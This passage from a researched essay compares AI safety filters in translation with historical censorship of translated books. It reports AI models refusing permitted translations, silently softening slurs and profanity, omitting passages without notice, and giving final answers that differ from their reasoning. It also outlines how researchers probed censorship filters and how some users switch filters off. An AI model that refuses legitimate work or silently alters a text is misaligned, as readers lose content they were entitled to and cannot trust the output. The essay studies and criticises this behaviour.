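The clearest evidence on the scale of softening comes from paraphrasing, which rewords a text in the same language. For *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 English sentences from the web that contained slurs and other sensitive or slang expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, without telling it to make the sentence more polite. The model refused outright only 232 times in 70,041 attempts, or 0.33 percent.

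Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were paraphrases. Only 15.6 percent of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6 percent had become informal. In one example, the word "individual" replaced a homophobic slur. GPT-4o-mini refused almost none of this material, so its refusal rate does not measure this softening.

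Rating errors could account for some of the shift, because a sentence in the top class can only move down. But errors should also move sentences up from the lower classes, and 87.1 percent of the formal sentences stayed formal. The bigger limitation is that the task was paraphrasing rather than translation. People ask for a paraphrase because they want different wording, so softening is easier to justify in a paraphrase than in a translation.

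In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) observed softening in translation itself when they tested models on social media posts in English and French. Gemma 2 9B tended to replace profanity with milder words. For example, it translated "un réveil casse couille" as "a rough awakening", where the human translator wrote "a pain in the ass of a wake-up".

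When the prompt included detailed rules, including one to preserve profanity, Gemma wrote "a shitty wake-up". COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, gave the mild version 72.70 and the blunt one 73.02. Nishimwe and colleagues treat differences of less than half a point as negligible, so a developer relying on these scores would have had little reason to notice the softening.

The rules also caused new problems. Gemma sometimes added swear words that were not in the original. Llama 3.1 8B, which also declined to translate abusive posts in *Translate, then Detect*, refused to translate up to 3 percent of the posts in a dataset without the special rules and up to 8 percent with them. The researchers suspect that the instruction to preserve profanity, which was meant to prevent softening, triggered the additional refusals.

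Both models also left out user names at the start of many posts. This is an omission by the definition above, but it probably has nothing to do with safety. A count of missing text is therefore weak evidence about safety measures unless someone checks what is missing.

### Refusals on more ordinary text

Refusals are much rarer in ordinary text. *MultiSlav* tested two older models on 997 sentences, each translated in 20 directions between English, Czech, Polish, Slovak and Slovene, for a total of 19,940 attempts per model. GPT-3.5 returned 109 empty replies (0.55 percent) and PaLM-2 returned 23 (0.12 percent). Google Translate skipped none of the controversial sentences.

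Newer models rarely refuse medical questions. Across nine languages, *HealMed* (2026) found explicit refusal rates of 0.44 percent for GPT-4o, 0.06 percent for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. Answering questions is a different task from translating, however. The study also counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information, so partial or watered-down answers would not have counted.

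For the translation of medical texts, there is no comparable rate, because *CAT-Translate* does not count the refused PubMed abstracts.

Any such rate can also go out of date quickly. Dai and colleagues repeated their test of Wikipedia articles every two weeks in 2025. In August, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. A translator who tested a model in July could have had gaps in their translations in September without changing anything.

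### Other differences between languages

In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 1.5 percent of the questions in Swahili and 2.0 percent of those in Zulu, but none in English, German or Spanish. The overall refusal rate of 0.44 percent does not show this difference, which matters most to people with fewer other tools.

The gaps were much larger in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), where models had to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40 percent of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o-mini refused as few as 0.44 percent of the Chinese ones. The researchers used different collections of posts for different languages, so language may not be the cause. They also suspect that models refused few Chinese posts because they failed to recognise the hate in them, in which case the low rates would indicate weak protection.

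Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to separate the effects of safety training from a model's weaker command of some languages. They compared each of four models with a copy that had lost its tendency to refuse. Both versions answered the same harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. The cost of safety in a language *L* is the share of comparisons that the unrestricted copy won:

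cost(*L*) = P(the unrestricted answer is more helpful, given *L*).

Subtracting the figure for English from the figure for *L* shows how much worse off speakers of *L* are. The difference was usually positive, most clearly for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Qwen3 was an exception, at 57.4 percent in English and between 44.1 and 55.6 percent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that barely took effect outside English, which also left speakers of those languages less protected from harmful replies.

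Refusals explained most of the safety-trained model's loss in helpfulness on the hardest of the three question sets, but little of it on the other two. There, the model answered, but its answers were often less complete or less practical. If translation follows the same pattern, comparing refusal rates will understate how unequally models treat different languages.

### From blocked sentences to incomplete documents

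A rate of 0.55 percent sounds negligible, but a document contains many sentences. If a filter blocked each sentence independently with that probability, the chance of at least one gap in a document of 200 sentences would be

1 − (1 − 0.0055)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About two thirds of such documents would be incomplete. At PaLM-2's rate of 0.12 percent, the share would still be about 21 percent.

But sentences in a document are not independent, because filters react to certain subjects and a document that mentions a killing once is likely to mention it again. A report on a murder trial may therefore lose many sentences, while a gardening manual may lose none.

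The data behind the 0.55 percent figure have the same problem. The 19,940 attempts used only 997 different sentences, each translated in 20 directions. From the published total alone, the 109 empty replies could come from as few as six sentences that GPT-3.5 blocked in almost every direction, or from as many as 109 that it blocked once each.

For a given average rate, this clustering leaves fewer documents with gaps, but more gaps in each of them. In 1,000 documents of 200 sentences each, a rate of 0.55 percent would mean 1,100 blocked sentences. If the blocks fell independently of one another, about 670 documents would have gaps, usually one or two each. If they all fell in war memoirs that lost 23 percent of their sentences, as Osman's did, only about 24 documents would have gaps, but each would be missing 46 sentences.

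## How human censors cut translated books

People have cut passages from translated books for centuries. In some countries a state office has read each book before publication and ordered the cuts. Publishers have also cut books without being asked, because they feared such an office or because a court had punished a competitor. Some editors faced no threat but cut passages they thought indecent to spare readers.

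### Review by a state office: Franco's Spain

For most of Francisco Franco's dictatorship, which lasted until 1975, Spanish publishers and theatre companies needed official permission for every book and play. The state kept the applications, the censors' reports and often the manuscripts. Since the 1990s, researchers in the TRACE project (from the Spanish for "censored translations") have used these files to reconstruct what happened to foreign works.

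In *Censored Translations in Franco's Spain*, Merino and Rabadán describe how Spanish censors handled Graham Greene's comedy *The Complaisant Lover*. The play opened in London in 1959 and ends with a husband and his wife's lover agreeing to share her. When the translator Alberto González-Vergel applied to stage it in Madrid in 1962, two of the three censors objected, and the full board later banned it. Officially, adultery did not and could not exist in Spain, and it made no difference that the couples in the play were British or that Greene was a Catholic.

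In 1965 José María Pemán, a well-known writer who supported the regime, submitted an adaptation of the same translation. The board rejected it by ten votes to three. Pemán eventually made all the changes the censors wanted, and the play reached the stage in 1968. The husband now had a stronger part, and the agreement between the two men was less explicit.

Merino and Rabadán do not mention any attempt to ask Greene about the changes. Audiences knew they were watching an adaptation, but Pemán gave them a misleading reason for it. He told a newspaper that he had acted as an "anaesthetist", rewriting a few lines to make the play easier for part of the Spanish public to understand. Greene was far more open about smaller cuts in London. The Lord Chamberlain, who licensed plays there, had found one adjective and a three-line passage too indecent for the stage. Greene disclosed this in a printed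 edition and invited readers to guess which ones.

Outright bans were rare, at least for novels. Rioja Barrocal (2010), in *English-Spanish Translations and Censorship in Spain 1962-1969*, counted the verdicts on 3,581 novels translated from English. The censors authorised 89 percent, marked passages for correction in 278 (8 percent) and rejected 72 (2 percent).

The censor answered a standard set of questions about each book. Did the book attack religion, morals, the Church, the regime or people who had worked with the regime? Were the offending passages typical of the whole? No written rules defined what counted as an attack in a novel, so the decisions were inconsistent.

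A 1966 press law made submission to the censors voluntary, but the authorities could still confiscate a finished edition and leave the publisher with the loss. Rioja Barrocal concludes that most publishers kept submitting their books and became more careful to cut them beforehand.

Translations cut under Franco are still in circulation. The Conversation's *Franco's invisible legacy* (2019) reports that Spanish public libraries still unknowingly lend thousands of censored volumes. Publishers in Latin America have reprinted some of these translations with the same cuts.

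### Cutting ahead of the censor: Soviet journals

The Soviet Union had a censorship office, Glavlit, but translators and editors did much of the cutting themselves. Sherry (2012), in *Censorship in Translation in the Soviet Union*, studied two journals that published foreign literature in Russian. For the later one, *Inostrannaia literatura*, the archive holds translators' typescripts with the editors' corrections, so Sherry could often tell who had made a change.

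In the early 1960s the journal published Erskine Caldwell's *Jenny by Nature*, an American novel about a reformed prostitute who rents out rooms. The translator kept several explicit lines, but the editor cut them. In one passage, a character warns another about violent men and describes an injury a friend once suffered. The Russian edition leaves out the injury but keeps the question that follows, whether anything "like that" happened to the listener, so "like that" has nothing to refer to. Nothing else marks the cut, though Sherry suggests the awkward join may have hinted to readers that something was missing.

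Strict official prudishness about sex led to such cuts. Sherry argues, however, that editors often removed just enough to get the rest into print, and that it was surprising for a Soviet journal to publish a novel on this subject at all. Editors also corrected translators who had been too cautious. In Greene's *The Quiet American*, the translators rendered "virginity" as "purity", and the editor changed it to "untouchedness", which is still a euphemism but less moralising. Even Glavlit, in its annual reports, criticised its censors for removing harmless material as well as for letting unsuitable material through.

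Foreign authors had little say in these decisions. The Soviet Union did not join an international copyright convention until 1973, so a journal did not legally need Caldwell's permission to publish the novel or cut it.

### Foreign authors in China

Chinese publishers need a contract with the author, and many of those contracts promise a faithful translation. PEN America's *Censorship and Conscience* (2015), based on interviews with dozens of authors, agents, translators and publishers, reports that books were often cut anyway. Publishers made nearly all the cuts themselves before publication. If they misjudged what the government would tolerate, they risked fines, closure or the loss of the book numbers they needed to publish.

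The Chinese edition of Paul Auster's novel *Sunset Park* lacked several pages about the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. Elsewhere in the book, Liu became "L." and China became "Country C.", which a reader could easily mistake for Auster's own literary device. Peng Lun, the publisher's deputy editor, called the changes "self-protection". A journalist who acted as go-between said Auster had agreed to them in advance. Auster denied it, and Peng admitted he had never sent an email to confirm the agreement.

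Other authors interviewed for the report, or discussed in it, had quite different experiences.

| Author and book | What the Chinese edition changed | Did the author agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Hass, preface to selected poems | Two sentences linking American interest in Chinese poetry to the Tiananmen Square protests | No. Hass found out on a book tour |
| Andrew Solomon, *The Noonday Demon* | Sections on gay and transgender issues, including some with no explicit content | No. Solomon found out when PEN America compared the editions |
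| Barbara De Angelis, *Secrets About Men Every Woman Should Know* | About 30 percent of the book, on sex | Her agent agreed without telling her |
| Henry Kissinger, *On China* | Two pages of conversation with Deng Xiaoping, and some wording | No. Kissinger heard of the plans a few weeks before publication and did not authorise them |
| Ezra Vogel, a biography of Deng Xiaoping | About a tenth, judging by Vogel's remark that 90 percent was better than nothing | Yes |
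| Joseph Esherick, *Ancestral Leaves* | Nine pages of cuts and revisions, down from the 27 first requested | Yes, after negotiation |

Esherick also got a statement into the preface that parts had been deleted or changed and that readers should treat the English version as authoritative. Chinese reporters then asked during the press tour for details of the cuts, so even a general notice can prompt readers to look for what is missing. PEN America recommends a note in the preface and, if possible, another at each cut. One Chinese writer thought publishers would accept such notes if they used "omitted" or "abridged" instead of "deleted".

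The number of pages cut is a poor measure of the damage, because changing one word can remove a judgement. Kissinger's English text calls the events at Tiananmen Square a "tragedy", while the Chinese edition calls them an "incident". The journalist Evan Osnos, who refused to revise about a quarter of a book for a Chinese publisher, gave the same reason when he told PEN America that counting what is cut was "the wrong way to look at it".

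Nobody knows how many translations Chinese publishers cut, because the publishers do not report it. Two literary agents told PEN America that only a small minority of titles ran into trouble. One of them added that publishers would not buy the rights to a very troublesome book, so a low rate among published books is compatible with strict control. Alexa Olesen, who wrote the PEN America report, was more alarmed, and recalls in ChinaFile's *Chinese Censorship of Western Books Is Now Normal. Where’s the Outrage?* being surprised at how often even seemingly innocuous books had lost passages.

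PEN America found authors divided on whether to accept cuts. Vogel and others argued that a partial book brings Chinese readers ideas they would otherwise not get. The Tibetan writer Tsering Woeser replied that accepting cuts turns censorship into self-censorship, even when the author agrees unwillingly. The decision depends largely on whether the rest of the book still makes its argument. Cuts to a study of family life may leave it largely intact, while a history of modern China that leaves out 1989 gives a false account of the period. Authors who learn of the cuts only afterwards don't get to make this decision and can do little except protest, as Hillary Clinton did over her memoir.

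### Prosecution: Zola in Victorian England

No office read novels before publication in Victorian England, so a publisher could learn that a book was legally obscene only when someone took the firm to court. This happened to Henry Vizetelly, who sold English translations of the French novelist Émile Zola. The National Vigilance Association, a campaign group, led the campaign against him. A court fined Vizetelly in 1888, and in 1889, after his firm had reissued Zola's novels with further cuts, another court jailed him for three months. *A Preface Is Written to the Public* describes the 1888 case as the only censorship trial in nineteenth-century England to target a literary text.

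According to The Independent's *Zola and the Victorians, by Eileen Horne*, Vizetelly's prosecutors chose *Nana*, *Piping Hot!* and *The Soil*, although the publisher's son Ernest had already tried to soften the translations. *The Soil* was especially hard to defend because it referred to incest and bestiality. The softening had evidently not made the books safe to publish, and no official had told the firm in advance how much would be enough.

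The firm misled its readers. It published eighteen Zola titles between 1884 and 1889, and *La “Fortune” de Zola au Royaume Uni* (2019) found that every title page advertised novels "translated without abridgment". A translator can soften a sentence without abridging it, but few buyers would have understood the promise that way.

The cuts continued after the trials. Zola published *L'Argent*, a novel about the stock exchange, in 1891. Asymptote's *A Full Zola Cycle* (2021) notes that Ernest Vizetelly's English version leaves out the squalor a boy named Victor lives in and the brutal assault he commits. It is unclear whether Zola agreed to these cuts.

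The translations of the 1880s were softened before anyone went to court, so the trials cannot fully explain the cuts. Fear of another prosecution very probably played a part, and the trials made mistakes more dangerous for publishers who were already cautious. Ernest Vizetelly resented the campaigners, and in *Émile Zola* (1904) he headed the chapter on these years "The British Pharisees".

### Expurgation for the reader's sake

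Expurgation means removing passages judged offensive from a work but still publishing it. The common English word for this, "bowdlerise", comes from an edition of Shakespeare, not a translation. In 1818 Thomas Bowdler, an English physician, published *The Family Shakspeare* in ten volumes, expanding an 1807 edition by his sister Henrietta. According to the title page, "nothing is added to the original text" and the only words left out are those that "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". The edition omits the prostitute Doll Tearsheet from *Henry IV, Part 2*, for example.

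Shakespeare had been dead for two centuries and could not object to the cuts. But buyers could tell from the title page what kind of edition they were getting, though not where each cut was, and they could buy the full text elsewhere. A Spanish theatregoer in 1968 was not warned about cuts and could not choose the full text instead.

Some translators instead left the offending passages out of English. In his 1903 English version of Boccaccio's *Decameron*, J. M. Rigg kept the explicit part of one story in the original Italian and wrote in a footnote that this followed precedent and needed no apology. Walter Ker's edition of the Roman poet Martial (1919–1920) has Latin and English on facing pages, but for the most obscene poems Ker used an Italian translation instead of an English one.

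Readers of these books can see exactly where the English stops and how much they are missing, and anyone who knows Italian can read on. The practice therefore hid the passages from a shop assistant who read only English, but not from a gentleman with a classical education.

English obscenity law encouraged the same distinction. Under an 1868 test, courts asked whether a text tended to corrupt the kind of people likely to get hold of it. A passage tolerable in a learned language could therefore be criminal in a cheap English edition. Rigg and Ker may have wanted to protect their readers, their publishers or both, and we can't tell which from their footnotes and facing pages.

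### Self-censorship by translators and publishers

Translation scholars use "self-censorship" for changes that people make before anyone orders them to. Rioja Barrocal follows the scholar Manuel Abellán in distinguishing two forms. In explicit self-censorship, a writer bargains by offering or accepting changes to save the rest of the text, as Pemán and Esherick did. Implicit self-censorship is an unconscious habit formed by history, society and even family.

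The translation scholar Josep Marco examined the Spanish censorship files on George Orwell's *Homage to Catalonia*, a memoir of the civil war that brought Franco to power. The files record bargaining between the censors and the publisher, Ariel, which mostly obeyed but kept as much of Orwell's account as it could where the censors hesitated. One report from 1964 argued that Spain could now let such things be said because 25 years of peace had made them look ridiculous. The Catalan translation appeared in 1969 and the Spanish one in 1970.

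The Spanish censors authorised 89 percent of the novels, but their files record only the cuts they demanded, not those that translators made out of habit. If a translator had already removed every doubtful scene from a novel, it would be recorded as authorised without changes.

Merino and Rabadán found indirect evidence of self-censorship in fake translations. Spanish authors wrote many westerns and other popular novels under English-sounding names such as Silver Kane, and publishers sold them as translations. The censors authorised 98.4 percent of these and demanded corrections in only 0.7 percent. They frequently corrected violence and bad language in real translations of popular fiction, which suggests that the Spanish authors had learned what to leave out, and not just that cheap westerns contained little to object to.

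Lange, Monticelli and Rundle (2022) describe how people in socialist states learned to judge what the party would permit, and note that the limits varied from place to place. Orwell's *1984* appeared legally in Slovenia in 1967, but not in Poland or the Soviet Union until 1988.

Translators also censor themselves without a dictatorship. In *Examining Self-Censorship*, Brownlie compares five British translations of Zola's *Nana* published between 1884 and 1992. Some changes in the earliest translation are obviously meant to avoid indelicate language. Others are subtler, and only close study shows how they reflect the sensibilities and ideology of the period.

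Sherry treats censorship as a continuum that runs from government intervention to norms people follow without noticing. This explains why so much text can disappear while official censors do so little. But if unconscious habit counts as censorship, any translator's preference for a polite word might count too, and the term would no longer distinguish an editor who is afraid from one who is only prim.

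One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the person would have kept the passage if there had been no penalty for printing it. The typescript of *Jenny by Nature* partly answers this, since it shows that the translator was willing to keep the explicit lines, but it doesn't show whether the editor disliked them or feared the consequences. For most older translations only the printed text survives, so we can't tell whether even the translator was willing to keep a passage.

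### Abridgement, adaptation and mistakes

A passage may be missing from a translation for reasons other than censorship. An abridgement shortens a book to save space or money, an adaptation reshapes it for a new audience or medium, and a translator may skip a line by accident. In censorship, someone removes a passage because of its content, believing that readers should not see it or that an authority will punish whoever prints it. Cuts made without that motive can be just as misleading, as in the abridged English *Mein Kampf* of 1933 and the first English version of *The Second Sex*.

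These labels are not always reliable. Merino and Rabadán use "adaptation" for changes that suit a modern audience, a theatre company or the official censor, so Pemán's version of Greene was both an adaptation and a censored text. An abridgement can also hide a choice about content, since an editor who has to cut 50 pages may cut the awkward ones first.

Mistakes can look like censorship, too. Jo Lusby, who ran Penguin's business in China, told PEN America that translators sometimes skip a passage because it is hard, or because they expect readers to find it distasteful. The second reason is close to expurgation. Sherry gives an example from the Russian *Quiet American*, in which a character says that others mumble, not that they "talk like poufs". The translators may have been avoiding a reference to homosexuality, or they may not have known the slang, since Soviet translators had little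 contact with English speakers.

A single missing passage rarely shows whether it was censored or left out by mistake. A pattern of omissions is better evidence, because censors tend to cut the same subjects repeatedly, while careless omissions should be scattered through the book. Drafts and letters are better still when they survive.

People also disagree about whether market pressure counts as censorship. IRSCL's *Reviews 2010* (2010) discusses a study of East German publishing by Gaby Thomson-Wohlgemuth, who asks whether there is a "moral border" between acceptable and unacceptable omissions. She argues that the pursuit of profit can also be a kind of censorship, since it greatly influences which books appear. The comparison is fair when it comes to what readers can find in the shops, but an author whom one publisher rejects for commercial reasons can try another, while a state ban applies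 to every publisher.

### A biography with its cuts left visible

In 2024 the Russian publisher AST released a translation of a book by Roberto Carnero, an Italian professor of literature, about the writer and film director Pier Paolo Pasolini, who was openly gay. Russia had banned what it calls homosexual propaganda to minors in 2013 and extended the ban to material for adults in 2022. AST cut many passages and printed black blocks in their place.

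Carnero estimated that about 70 of 400 pages (17.5 percent) were hidden, according to Alturi's *Russian publisher redacts book on gay Italian director amid LGBT crackdown*. Storyfa's *Gay director's life story redacted to evade Russia's anti-LGBT law* gives the share as "up to a fifth". These are press figures, not a line-by-line count, but they agree fairly well.

Carnero's Italian publisher called him in March to say that AST would publish the book only with severe cuts. He didn't see how extensive the cuts were until the book went on sale, and he compared the result to what happens in dictatorships.

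Cambridge University Library's *Attention, part of the text is blanked out* (2025) describes a copy of a book that the library bought as an example of censorship. Blocks cover the hidden text but preserve its length and layout. On one page a footnote is still visible, but a block covers the asterisk that refers to it. The warning on the back cover reads "Attention, part of the text is", followed by another blank.

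The blocks show where each cut falls, so the library's readers can look up the missing words in the Italian edition. One block hides words about mutilating a text. They end a sentence in which the speaker complains of being left with half-dead proofs "da correggere e da castrare" (to correct and to castrate).

AST said that publishing the whole text was "impossible", and it had grounds for caution, since police arrested employees of another large Russian publisher under the same law in 2025. Its reason for showing the cuts is less certain. The arts site Nemoskva (2024) called the edition a statement against censorship, which is plausible, but this is a reviewer's interpretation, not AST's explanation. The stranded footnote also suggests that someone simply covered up pages already typeset, which would have been quicker than editing them.

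The company did not always make its cuts visible. Later in 2024, AST published a book by another Italian, Paolo Nori, about the poet Anna Akhmatova. According to The New Times' *AST Publishing House partially shortened and corrected the book* (2025), the Russian text omits references to Vladimir Putin and replaces the word "war" throughout with "special military operation". In his foreword, Nori warns Russian readers that this is not the book as he wrote it. They know that something has changed, but nothing on the page shows that "special military operation" replaced "war".

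## Is a safety filter a censor?

AST's staff changed Nori's text by hand, but several online translators in China cut political text automatically. Most people would readily call that censorship, so comparing a safety filter with these translators makes it easier to say whether the filter is a censor too.

### Five translation services in China

In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) tested five translation services for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Four belong to Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao) and one is Microsoft's Bing Translate. Between September and November 2023, the team fed them two lists from earlier research, one of 18,863 names in Chinese and one of 505,904 keywords and phrases that other products had censored. The researchers found 11,634 different rules, each a word, or a combination of words in a certain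 order, that makes a service withhold text.

Chinese law holds companies responsible for what appears on their services but mostly leaves them to work out what it forbids. The authorities can fine a company that lets too much through or revoke its licence, and they can block foreign companies.

An empty reply could mean either censorship or a failed connection. To tell the two apart, the team added a last line containing only a long string of digits, which none of the services translated or changed. If the digits came back without the line above them, the service had received the text and removed that line. This didn't work for Bing, which erased everything, including the digits, so the team counted lines instead. If they sent three lines and got three back, even blank ones, Bing had finished processing the text. Where neither method worked, the script entered some digits first, waited for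 them to appear, then added the test text and checked whether the digits vanished.

An algorithm then narrowed blocked texts down to the words responsible. Baidu blocked the name of the South Korean actor Jo Jung-suk, for example, only because of its last character, 奭. The character looks like a person with a load on each shoulder, and critics use it to mock Xi Jinping's claim that he used to carry 100 kilograms of grain.

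The team put a harmless sentence, "the apple is on the tree", after the trigger to see how much text each service removed. They also checked whether the services censored the translation as well as the source text.

| Service | Rules found with the keyword list | What the service did | Did it also check the translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not tested (344 found with the list of names) | Refused to translate and showed an error | No |
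| Baidu | 131 | Removed the sentence or line | Yes, by the same rules |
| Bing | 31 | Returned a blank | No |
| Tencent | 2,452 | Usually removed the sentence or line, sometimes everything | Yes, by the same rules |
| Youdao | 9,414 | Removed the sentence or line | Yes, by different rules |

Only Alibaba showed an error message, and its wording ("Query csi check not pass") would have meant little to most users. Tencent removed the whole text for just 15 rules, all of them ways of referring to Xi. It also dropped the sentence "Mao Zedong was a leader of China", which contains no criticism.

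The total of 11,634 should be read with caution, because Youdao accounts for about four fifths of it. Some of Youdao's rules are strings that a person is unlikely to have written, such as the character for "screw" repeated six times and followed by fragments of a nickname for Xi. Ruo and colleagues suspect that Youdao was using a machine-learning classifier. If so, some of the "rules" reflect a classifier's decisions rather than entries on a list, and Youdao's censor worked much like a safety filter.

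The team sorted a sample of 286 rules by subject. Most were political or religious, covering dissidents, party leaders, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Some censored terms were in code, such as "May 35th" for 4 June. Only one rule in the sample concerned erotic content, which surprised the researchers because other Chinese platforms censor it heavily. Gemini's filter, by contrast, often flagged sentences in Osman's memoir as sexually explicit and had no category for criticism of a government.

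These tests show what the services would remove, but not how much they removed from ordinary documents. A service with 31 broad rules could damage more texts than one with thousands of obscure rules. Tekgürler, by contrast, had an exact loss rate for one book but no access to the rules that caused the loss.

### From translators to chatbots

Chinese chatbots can also translate, and they have filters too. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested five of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, with 80 sensitive questions. They asked each question five times in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the company's server. Filters outside the models blocked some questions before the model answered and some answers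 after the model had begun writing them. In some cases, nearly the whole answer had reached the user's computer before an error message replaced it on the screen.

These were questions rather than requests for translation, but a text pasted into the same chat window for translation presumably passes through the same filters.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent.

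Chinese models might differ for reasons other than censorship, such as their training data or their customers. Pan and Xu tested this in two ways. If Chinese-language training data were the whole cause, each model should behave very differently in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the companies were just more cautious in general, their models should also refuse milder questions, but the Chinese models refused far less on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the most willing of the four to answer, was also the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This suggests that the rules may have played a part, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

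A model can also suppress information without refusing to answer. According to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek returned an error or nothing on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. On others, its written reasoning differed in content from its final answer, most noticeably when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or included language that might mobilise people. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

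### Narrow and broad definitions of censorship

On a narrow definition, censorship happens when an authority suppresses ideas on purpose. Pan and Xu use an even narrower definition, which covers only restrictions that a government requires and companies carry out. What the Chinese translators did meets both definitions.

On a broad definition, censorship is any control that systematically keeps content from readers, whatever its purpose. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) includes the word "deliberate" in its definition but drops the requirement in a footnote, because outsiders often cannot tell what a company intended.

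They also distinguish hard from soft censorship. In hard censorship, the model refuses, the service returns an error, or a prewritten message replaces the answer. In soft censorship, the answer looks complete but leaves out or plays down something important. In a translation, an open refusal would be hard censorship, and a silent omission or a softened sentence would be soft.

Noels and colleagues applied these definitions to 156,486 descriptions of political figures by 14 models. Only 3.3 percent were refusals. To detect soft censorship, they counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or a form of praise that at least 80 percent of the models had included. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese politicians but left out a lot. The evidence for these omissions is thin, because the models agreed on an accusation or praise concerning crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures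 born in China.

The source text determines what a translation should contain, which makes it a better standard than a vote among models. Soft censorship should therefore be easier to prove in a translation than in an answer to a question.

### The argument that safety filters censor

The case for calling a safety filter a censor rests on four premises.

1. The filter removes passages because of their subject.
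2. It does so systematically.
3. The reader did not choose the rule.
4. The reader often gets no notice.

On the broad definition, the first three are enough. The fourth makes the practice worse but can't be essential, because Alibaba showed its users an error and was still censoring. Each premise is open to challenge, and some of the challenges also apply to the narrow definition.

**Mistakes.** One objection to the first premise is that many blocks are errors, not policy. When Gemini's filter apparently took an Ottoman workshop for a brothel, the block did not reflect a policy about blacksmiths. But some blocks, such as those of rape accusations, can follow from the provider's own definitions. Censors also make mistakes, as Baidu did with the Korean actor, but they are still censors.

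We can learn something about what a company wants from which omissions it would consider mistakes. If Google's engineers saw the sentence about the workshop, they would probably be glad to have it translated. Tencent's engineers would not be glad to have a missing sentence about Xi translated, because their filter was meant to remove it. Google later left its adjustable filters off by default, which also suggests that it had no particular wish to keep such sentences from readers.

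**Chance.** A control can miss some passages and still be systematic if it makes some subjects much more likely to disappear than others, and the memoir shows that pattern clearly. The second premise seems doubtful because the same request can fail once and succeed the next time, but the Chinese services are inconsistent too. Ablove and colleagues found that the chatbots blocked questions very consistently but answers much less so, and 4 to 5 percent of Tencent's rules had stopped working by the time Ruo and colleagues rechecked them.

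A defender of the filters can answer the third premise by pointing out that some users can switch them off. Tekgürler notes that people who reach Gemini through its programming interface can change the safety settings, much as they can run their own copy of DeepSeek without the layer that blocks questions about Tiananmen. However, Noels and colleagues point out that people who use Gemini's app cannot control the settings, and even programmers cannot turn off the fixed protections. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's refusals are also built into the model that people download.

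The person who can change the settings is often not the reader. For example, a programmer at an aid organisation might choose the filter's threshold, and a lawyer might read the translation months later. Bing similarly applied Chinese censorship based on the location of the person using its translator, so a sentence written in Toronto could be missing from the translation read in Taipei because the person who translated it was in Shanghai.

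A reader who distrusts one translator can try another. For example, a Polish user whose sentence GPT-3.5's filter had blocked could paste it into Google Translate. State censorship differs because a state can close off the alternatives. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Google had withdrawn its translator from the country before the Citizen Lab tests.

But people look for another tool only if they know something is missing. Switching products may not help, because many are built on the same few models. And some users, such as historians of the Ottoman Empire, work with languages for which there is no comparable tool.

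Reserving the word "censorship" for governments, as some people do, would exclude too many censors. It would mean that a company that declines to translate a passage is only deciding what service to offer. But Alibaba and Tencent are companies, and publishers in China, not officials, made nearly all the cuts that PEN America studied. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, also calls political refusals by privately developed models "censorship".

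Whether a government requires the filtering matters more than who owns the filter. China's 2023 rules require many AI services to pass a security assessment before release, and they forbid content that endangers "national unity and social stability". By contrast, nobody has suggested that a government asked Google to withhold a passage about the beating of an Ottoman prisoner.

Pressure on a company can still lead it to overblock, even if nobody orders it to remove a particular text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, explain this with the legal idea of collateral censorship. If the authorities punish a company for what it lets through but not for what it wrongly removes, the safest course is to remove too much. The paper is about Chinese political control, but providers of safety filters have much the same incentive. A provider may end up in the newspapers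 if its model translates bomb-making instructions, but it will probably never hear about a sentence its filter dropped from a witness statement.

On the narrow definition, the argument fails because the designers of a safety filter don't intend to suppress an idea. The people who design a violence filter intend to block descriptions of violence, but they don't intend to stop anyone from learning that soldiers killed a farmer, and would have no reason to. The designers of a rule against "64 massacre" do want to stop people from learning about killings by soldiers.

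The broad definition leaves out intent because the reader's loss is the same with or without it. A state's intent to censor can also affect a model through its training data. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) studied what happens when developers train models on text that a state has already censored. They asked popular models identically worded questions in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in Traditional characters, the main script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Asked about the Uyghurs in Traditional characters, ChatGPT described camps and genocide, while in Simplified characters it mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. Every model they tested showed some bias of this kind.

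OpenAI presumably did not want to play down the camps, but Chinese officials did, and their earlier cuts affected the answer. A translation model could be affected in the same way, although it has less room to leave things out because it has a source text to follow.

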